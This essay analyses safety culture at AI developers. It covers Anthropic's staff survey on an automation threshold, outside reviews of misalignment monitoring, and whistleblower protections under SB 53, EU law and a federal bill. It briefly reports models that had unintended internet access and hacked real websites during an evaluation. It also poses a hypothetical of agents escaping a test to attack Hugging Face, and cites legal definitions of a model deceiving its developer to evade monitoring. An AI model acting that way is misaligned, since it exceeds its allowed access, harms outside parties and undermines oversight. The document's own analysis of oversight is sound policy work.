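Safety problems can be hard for staff to notice. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The people running the evaluation presumably believed the models were offline and so had no reason to check.

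Dangers that no framework lists are even easier to miss. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks and found that none committed to a process for identifying new kinds of risk. If a model were dangerous in an unexpected way, a company might learn of it only because an employee happened to notice and thought it worth mentioning.

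Unreported breaches can also have legal consequences. SaferAI notes that a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Regulators can't easily see what happens inside a company, so they will probably depend on employees to recognize violations.

### Sixteen employees and one threshold

In early 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, but its tests no longer gave a clear answer. The company had decided that a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would show that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

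The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if Anthropic improved the software tools around it. The company included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the sample more representative. Anthropic stated in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

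The first answers were less reassuring. Five of the 16 had chosen something other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic sent those five direct messages and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly said that Opus 4.6 fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. So 11 people initially thought the model unlikely to qualify, 15 did after the messages, and the published summary implied 16. METR called the last step inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. (Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers elsewhere, in the technical report on the model.)

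If Anthropic's explanation is right, the survey accidentally showed that at least one of 16 technical employees, and perhaps as many as five, understood the company's threshold differently from the people who wrote the question. The others may have misread it too. Apparently nobody asked the 11 who gave reassuring answers whether they had imagined a harder threshold than the official one, and checking only the alarming answers can only make a model look less capable.

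METR had seen only summaries of these conversations. It found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure, but warned that employees may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. The survey can't have been anonymous, since Anthropic knew whom to message. The survey's title named the safety level that the company was trying to rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee who wanted to please the company could easily have worked out which answer it expected.

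The answer options caused a bigger problem. Someone who put the chance of crossing the threshold at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% would both have ticked "<50%". Anthropic was using these answers to argue that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and a 45% chance would hardly support that. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write a percentage. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it was automating research.

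Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance of getting one with three months of work. This time Anthropic did not follow up, although it suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would have lowered the numbers again.

If those were five different people, 28% of respondents gave a worrying answer about Mythos Preview, compared with 31% who initially did so about Opus 4.6. Yet Mythos Preview was much more capable. Staff typically reported that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and the average estimate for Mythos Preview was about fourfold. A moderate increase in worrying answers might not show up in samples this small. But people may also expect more of an "entry-level researcher" as models improve, in which case the survey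 would keep giving reassuring results for too long.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. The company admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". This method avoids the problem of a badly worded form, but the officer can only weigh what employees choose to mention. Anthropic also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that each contribution was smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. It acknowledged a selection bias because it had focused on the impressive claims. This approach would have missed any project to which the model had contributed more than anyone realized.

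Even with better access, reviewers may not reach a clear answer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Two well-informed employees could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold even if both understood the policy.

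### What outsiders found

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that estimate for METR in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

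If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, the company needs to know what its models can do, and the surveys show how uncertain that knowledge is. Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. An employee who read only the public version would probably also have trusted the monitoring too much.

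Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it. The reviewers worked only from the internal risk report, so they could assess its reasoning but not whether the staff behind it agreed with its conclusions.

Two broader assessments graded how companies govern their safety decisions. SaferAI used 65 criteria, some of them about risk culture, and read only the frameworks. The second, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), had seven experts grade nine companies on a wider range of evidence, including their whistleblowing records:

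| Company | SaferAI's score for governance provisions | Future of Life Institute's grade for governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− |

SaferAI scored xAI's written provisions slightly above Google DeepMind's, but the experts failed xAI and gave Google DeepMind a C−. This is consistent with written promises being a poor guide to practice, though the two assessments also used different criteria and came out months apart. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which was rewritten in February 2026.

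In both assessments, reviewers found it hard to tell who can stop a release. SaferAI reports that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt deployment independently of executives, and it urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. An employee who wants to challenge a release may likewise not know whom to persuade, or may persuade the advisers and see an executive overrule them.

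Neither assessment measured what staff understand. SaferAI scored risk culture on the commitments in companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute sent companies 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. But the companies answered for themselves, so their replies are also statements of official strategy. Asking a random sample of each company's staff some of the same questions would show how closely their answers match the company's.

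### Warnings that stop halfway

A company can fail to act on a danger that its staff understand. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended waiting for warmer weather because they feared the cold would stop rubber O-rings from properly sealing the rockets' joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The most senior officials responsible for the launch did not hear about the disagreement beforehand. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

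Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings on the space shuttle since 1981. Each time, they and their managers followed the official procedures and concluded that the risk was acceptable, until damage that had once been alarming seemed routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she rejects the idea that managers knowingly broke the rules to stay on schedule. By the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers in effect had to prove that flying was dangerous, and their charts did not convince NASA. A presidential commission later found damage on all four flights with O-ring temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Nobody had made this comparison before the launch, although the data were available.

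Something somewhat similar may be happening to capability thresholds. Anthropic had treated a score below 0.6 as reassuring, but Opus 4.6 scored higher. When Mythos Preview scored 0.65, Anthropic described high scores on its research tests as "the expected outcome for a model at this capability level". The company has also rewritten its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant help but says they don't meet the new threshold.

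The comparison with Challenger has limits. A test that a model passes easily may be out of date, and Anthropic published these changes, while the people who approved the launch never heard the engineers' objection. Still, a researcher who joins the company today will learn that high scores are normal, and may need to ask a longer-serving colleague to find out that they were once meant as a warning.

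Thiokol's engineers spoke up, but many people don't. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken explain why. Managers often fear negative feedback and assume they know best, so they centralize decisions and create few ways for criticism to reach them. Employees see how managers treat colleagues who object, talk it over, and come to share the belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. New employees can adopt this belief without having had a warning rejected.

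Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in ordinary jobs for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Movchan's finding that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet in a meeting therefore probably doesn't mean that AI companies are unusually repressive, though their employees may be keeping quiet about different things.

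Accepting anonymous reports can make speaking up less dangerous, but employees who think speaking up is pointless will change their minds only if they see a warning make a difference. OpenAI's staff may have received mixed signals this fall. The company shelved a model that failed its alignment tests, which suggests that bad results affect its decisions, and days later it confirmed dismissing three safety researchers.

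### Do doubters make better overseers?

Oversight might improve when some staff disagree with the official strategy. Staff who doubt a safeguard have a reason to keep trying to break it after the first passing result, when those who trust it might stop. If everyone at Anthropic had shared the official view of Opus 4.6, the survey would have produced no alarming answers for the company to investigate. Anthropic has also used at least one worried employee as a reviewer. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote a published internal review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and Hubinger later publicly doubted that the company was on track to solve alignment.

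This argument applies only to the belief gap. An evaluator who doesn't know what the framework requires won't look harder for violations, and one who defines "safe" differently may look hard for the wrong thing.

A well-informed doubter helps oversight only if she reports what she finds. Suppose an evaluation has a hidden flaw, which a doubter has a 30% chance of finding and a believer a 10% chance. If the doubter thinks managers won't listen, she might report only 20% of what she finds, while the believer reports 80%. The company would learn of the flaw from her 6% of the time and from him 8% of the time, even though she is three times as likely to find it. Doubters may also become careless if they consider the tests a formality, and some will leave, as Bengio has urged them to.

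A developer could test this by giving staff with different views of the strategy evaluations that contain the same planted mistake, then recording who finds it and who reports it. I expect staff who doubt the strategy to find more mistakes, but whether they report more probably depends on how the company treated the last person who reported one. Thiokol's engineers looked hard and found the right danger before the Challenger disaster, so a lack of doubt did not cause it.

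### Auditors by the end of December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline is part of carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to measure companies against.

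The commitment to an internal team could make the most difference at SpaceX, which owns xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team this summer. An internal team is well suited to finding meaning gaps because it can read confidential material and follow technical arguments. For example, it could show researchers and executives the same borderline test result and compare their verdicts. But its members would depend on the company for their pay and would probably own its shares.

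Outside auditors are more independent, although the company still hires them. They could ask a random sample of staff to state what the framework requires of them, or set off a practice alarm at night and time the response. For a survey like Anthropic's, an auditor should see the original answers and talk privately to everyone who changed theirs and to a few people who didn't. METR did neither for Opus 4.6, and it published its review in May, months after the model's public release.

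To find conduct gaps, an auditor could review a random sample of past decisions instead of relying on leaks. If a company made 100 safety decisions in a year and broke its rules in five, an auditor who examined 20 of the 100 would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one violation. Over several audits, the share of violations found would approach the true 5%, whereas leaks greatly exaggerate it. But the auditor needs a complete list of decisions to sample from. If a manager let a training run continue past an alarm and nobody recorded it as a decision, the auditor would learn of it only if an employee mentioned it.

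## Whistleblowing: which gaps an employee can report, and to whom

In 2022 Microsoft tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 in a version of Bing in India, although OpenAI's safety board had not approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, and admitted it only after a former OpenAI employee reported the test and the press looked into it. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, recalled the episode in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An auditor who sampled the company's recorded decisions might never have found this conduct gap. It came out through whistleblowing, an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

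Suppose an evaluator at a large developer in San Francisco discovers that her company is about to release a model without running a test that its safety framework requires. She can tell her manager, use the company's internal channel for reporting concerns, write to a regulator or call a journalist. How well the law protects her depends largely on her job description and on which document contains the commitment her company is breaking.

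### The exit agreements of 2024

A few years ago, an OpenAI employee in her position would first have had to worry about her contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize a former employer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the agreements.

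That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the "right to warn" letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared involved conduct that was still legal. The signatories wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. Both are inside the company, but the letter had also asked for routes outside it.

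In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They wrote that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to stop anyone from talking to regulators and published its whistleblowing policy that October.

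Non-disparagement agreements mostly hide belief gaps, because they stop people from saying that a company's strategy is wrong. Someone bound only by a confidentiality agreement can criticize the strategy, but can't publish the test log that would prove a conduct gap.

### Reporting inside the company

OpenAI's policy allows staff to raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company policies, and the company has run a 24-hour anonymous Integrity Line since April 2024. The policy handles AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, so the evaluator could report the missing test without accusing a colleague of anything. Transformer criticized the 2024 version for its lack of detail about protections and noted that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company in a dispute. OpenAI later expanded the policy after the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and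 other experts reviewed it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier developers.

Anthropic was the second major developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, apparently in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company has an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI reviewed the policy. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president. The officer also makes the main judgment about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so an employee who thinks that judgment was wrong would be complaining about the person who normally receives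 complaints. The president is more independent of the decision but is still an executive. AIWI noted as strengths that outside research partners and evaluators seem able to use the channel, and that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring how well its system works.

AIWI's ratings list Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy but have not published it. For Alibaba, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found only a code of ethics that mentions whistleblower rules and directs staff to a compliance officer. Employees can't show an unpublished policy to a lawyer or a friend outside the company without first asking permission, though the policy itself may still be good. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, responded to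 AIWI's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

### What insiders think of these channels

AIWI also interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. It found that a large share did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. Its research also suggests that many staff don't trust these systems. They suspect that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel is a trap and using it would make their working lives harder. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing.

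AIWI does not give the number of interviewees, and it campaigns for companies to publish their policies, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. They fit the results of AIWI's staff survey, but AIWI probably reached many of the same people both times. The remark about training is useful even if only one company works that way, because a company can easily fix the problem by making the training mandatory, so that managers learn nothing from the attendance list.

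One of AIWI's survey respondents expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such consequences are hard for any law to address. A court can order a company to reinstate someone it fired, but an employee who stops being invited onto interesting projects may never be able to prove why.

Weak internal channels also matter to people who eventually report externally. Three quarters of those who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to address the problem within their organizations, according to a 2021 SEC report that AIWI cites.

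### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives new rights to "covered" employees, whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. One such incident would be a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An evaluator is almost certainly covered, a salesperson is not, and a pretraining engineer may not be. The definition does not mention contractors.

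A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model that commits serious crimes without human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

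She can also report a violation of the law's transparency rules, which require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Releasing a model without a test the framework requires is therefore a violation, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A materially misleading statement about compliance is also a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. The employee always needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so the law can protect her even if she is wrong.

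Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so the law does not obviously protect the kind of contact for which Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, and the court can award her lawyers' fees. The court can also order temporary relief before it decides the case, and must consider whether the company's action would deter her colleagues from reporting. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

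This rule could decide a case when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. An outsider can't tell who is right, but even if she is, SB 53 might not have helped her, because harm to children who use a chatbot probably doesn't meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

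SB 53 also addresses some of the problems that AIWI's interviewees described. Developers must either post a notice of these rights in the workplace or send one to every covered employee each year and have them acknowledge it. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) welcomes this requirement but criticizes the law's protections. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal process that gives the person who reported a concern monthly updates. Every quarter, they must share the reports with directors and officers, except anyone accused in the report. Monthly updates could help persuade staff that reporting isn't useless, if the updates contain new information.

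Employees who aren't covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections are still protected under an older California law if they report illegal acts. A pretraining engineer who learned about the missing test could therefore report it as a violation of SB 53. But if she reported a grave danger that broke no rule, SB 53 would not protect her, although it would protect the evaluator for making the same report.

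### The EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive is the main source of protection for whistleblowers, and member states carry it out through national laws. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former employees, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report the breach inside the company or go directly to an authority. In November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting AI companies to it.

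Under the directive, going public is a last resort, but an employee is protected in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on her report in time or the public is in imminent danger. People who suffer retaliation can claim compensation under national law, and the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

The evaluator in San Francisco could use the EU's tool if the model were on sale in Europe, but it is much more doubtful that European law could get her job back in California.

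### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects employees who report dangerous AI. Staff of publicly traded companies may have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if their report concerns securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. This protection could become more useful as AI developers go public, because a company that misled investors about its safety tests might be committing fraud. In October 2026, three House members introduced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Rep. Jan Schakowsky's office.

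The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced. According to Sen. Chris Coons' office (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025), the bill responds to severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage people from talking to the government. In June 2026 Coons and Chuck Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

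The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report violations of federal law related to AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people inside the company with the power to act. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. No contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration first.

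The bill's biggest advantage over SB 53 is that the danger would not have to be catastrophic. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that the company's agents might break out of a test and attack Hugging Face, and had expected $10 million of damage. That is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but it could well be a substantial and specific danger. A similar standard already protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee can speak up.

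The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could weaken this advantage. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, argue that the phrase would make employees prove that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A company that had held two meetings and added a filter could claim it responded appropriately. The bill doesn't define the phrase, and they expect that courts would take years to settle its meaning. They want Congress to delete the wording.

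They also object that the bill does not cover outside evaluators. An evaluator at METR might discover that a developer had reported only its reassuring results, but the developer is not her employer, so she would have no claim if it retaliated by cutting off her work. A law's definition of who is covered can decide many cases. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary and not for the listed company. Congress later amended the law to cover employees of subsidiaries.

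Whistleblowers also can't be sure of recovering unvested shares. Suppose a company fires a researcher who earns $400,000 a year and has $3 million in unvested shares, and she wins her case a year later. Double back pay would come to $800,000 plus interest. Reinstatement might also restore her shares, but case law on unvested equity is unsettled. If the court found their value too speculative to award, she would have been better off keeping quiet. Gitau and colleagues recommend that the bill mention equity explicitly.

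Congress might also pass federal protections as part of a deal that blocks state AI laws. A separate draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions but would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other organizations had already rejected such a trade because it would leave employees with fewer violations to report. In the evaluator's case, skipping the test is illegal only because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. If Congress suspended that rule without replacing it, she would have to show that the missing test posed a substantial danger.

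### The four gaps under each law

| Gap | SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: staff don't know what the framework requires | Only if their ignorance leads to a breach or a catastrophic risk, or if the framework promised training that never happened | Only if it leads to a breach of EU law | Only if it leads to a breach of federal law or an unanswered danger |
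| Meaning: staff and leaders define "safe" differently | Only if the leaders' definition breaks the framework or makes a public statement misleading | Only if their definition leads to a breach of EU law | Only if a substantial danger goes unanswered as a result |
| Belief: an employee doubts that the strategy will work | Only if she has reasonable cause to see a specific danger of catastrophe | Possibly, if the company is failing in its duty to reduce systemic risks | Only if she can point to a specific danger and a poor response |
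| Conduct: the company breaks its stated strategy | Yes, if the promise is in the framework that the law requires | Only if it also breaks EU law | Only if it also breaks federal law or leaves a substantial danger unanswered |

The evaluator should also check her own understanding of the company's safety strategy, in case she is relying on a promise it has since dropped. SB 53 protects employees who make reasonable mistakes, but the company could argue that hers was unreasonable because she could have checked the current version on its website in five minutes.

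### Disagreement, danger and broken promises

Critics of whistleblower law sometimes say that it covers illegality and grave danger but not disagreement with a strategy, and the table largely supports this. Jacob Coxon resigned over Anthropic's decision to accept the race, but no regulator could investigate that decision as a violation. He feared danger from the whole industry's future models, which would probably not count as a specific danger.

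But a belief gap can become reportable when it concerns a particular model. Suppose the evaluator doubts her company's safeguards against biological weapons. Writing to the attorney general that they will never be good enough would only state an opinion, but writing that the safeguard on next week's model failed in 40 of 100 attempts to get instructions for making a pathogen would probably describe a specific danger. She would still have to connect that danger to the law's threshold of 50 casualties. Some worries are harder to report this way. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst, told Transformer that it was unclear whether laws about public health would cover dangers such as AI persuasion.

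Protecting every disagreement would be a mistake. A company could hardly dismiss anyone who had once criticized its strategy, and the attorney general would have to review complaints about decisions that are legal and perhaps sensible. Employees who think the strategy is wrong mainly need to be free to say so in public, so the fight over non-disparagement agreements mattered more for belief gaps than any of these laws.

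In 2025, a California working group on frontier AI published a draft report that supported protecting people who disclose legal but dangerous conduct. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) objected that the draft seemed to limit this protection to disclosures of conduct that violates the company's own policies, which would be highly unusual. LawAI was right to object, because a company could then have left its staff unprotected by making no commitments in its policies. SB 53 avoids this problem by making danger and violations separate grounds for a report.

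It is harder to decide whether a broken promise should count when nobody is in danger. One reason to count it is that a regulator can check whether a test took place much more easily than whether a model is dangerous. But fining companies for broken promises gives them a reason to promise less, for example by writing "we will consider appropriate testing" instead of "we will run this test before every release". SB 53 partly limits this by listing topics that a framework has to address, but a company can address them vaguely. The rule still seems worth having, since without it even a precise promise would be unenforceable.

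The rule also makes it important which document requires the missing test. For SB 53, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a governance framework for legal compliance alongside its Preparedness Framework. If only the better-known document requires the test, the evaluator's lawyer could argue that it also counts as a framework under the law's broad definition, but the evaluator would be risking her job on that argument. At Anthropic, the internal channel would be the simpler choice because it exists specifically for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

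### Thirty whistleblowers

Nobody has enough cases from AI developers to show what usually happens to people who report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) instead uses cases from other industries, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common types of wrongdoing.

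At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, though many also had other motives. At least a third had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to avoid taking the whistleblowers' flattering explanations at face value.

Many of them also had reasons to stay silent. Fear of retaliation was present in 43–83% of cases, doubt that anyone would act on the report in 40–83%, and social pressure in 47–77%. The ranges are wide because the sources often don't show what people were afraid of. Their limits treat unclear cases the way the survey bounds treat people who didn't reply. AIWI heard about the first two reasons at AI developers, and both are usual causes of organizational silence.

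Of the 30 whistleblowers, 57–67% faced retaliation and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. Only four (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it, but two later lost it. Half of the 30 first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it externally.

These numbers don't predict what would happen to an AI employee. The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and became famous, and retaliation may have helped make some of them famous. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to appear on such lists, so the 13% is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. The finding that most people eventually report outside their organization is more trustworthy, since research on less famous whistleblowers shows the same shift.

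At least 90% of the whistleblowers in the sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Employees of AI developers may find this much harder because secrecy between teams can limit what each of them knows. For example, an employee who knows that a test is missing may not know that the framework requires it.

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the SEC does with awards of 10–30% of the penalty. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward, and SB 53's fines are too small to fund an attractive one. At the SEC's rates, the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would earn a whistleblower between $100,000 and $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million Kokotajlo risked to keep his right to criticize.

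### Secrets worth keeping

AI developers have good reasons to limit what employees disclose. A competitor could use details of a training method, and a hostile government could use details of how the company guards its models. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* points out that lawmakers have to weigh these interests against the value of what whistleblowers reveal.

How much sensitive information a disclosure reveals depends partly on the gap being reported. An evaluator who wants to show that her company skipped a test needs the framework, the release date and perhaps an email from her manager, none of which would help anyone build a weapon or copy the model. Evidence that a biological safeguard doesn't work is riskier to share, because the best evidence is a set of prompts that get past it. An employee could give a regulator the failure rate and withhold the prompts until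 the regulator had a secure way to receive them.

Secrecy can also make security worse. If an employee finds that outsiders could steal a model, a rule that stops her from telling the government protects the company's reputation but leaves the model exposed. The federal bill would protect reports of such lapses.

SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them to other parts of government. This is a sensible compromise if the attorney general's office has people who can understand a report about a model's behavior and act on it quickly. Many insiders would doubt that, since none of the respondents to AIWI's staff survey had much confidence in the government on this point.

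Gitau and colleagues therefore want the federal bill to protect going public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent, which would bring the bill closer to European law. But a frightened employee could misjudge the danger and irreversibly publish something that helps attackers. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting employees who reveal publicly that a test is missing or a safeguard has failed, but not those who publish instructions for exploiting the failure.

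From January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of reports from covered employees. A low number of reports could mean that developers followed their frameworks almost perfectly, or that most of their staff didn't know they could report. In a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which AIWI cites, companies with more reports faced fewer government fines and serious lawsuits.
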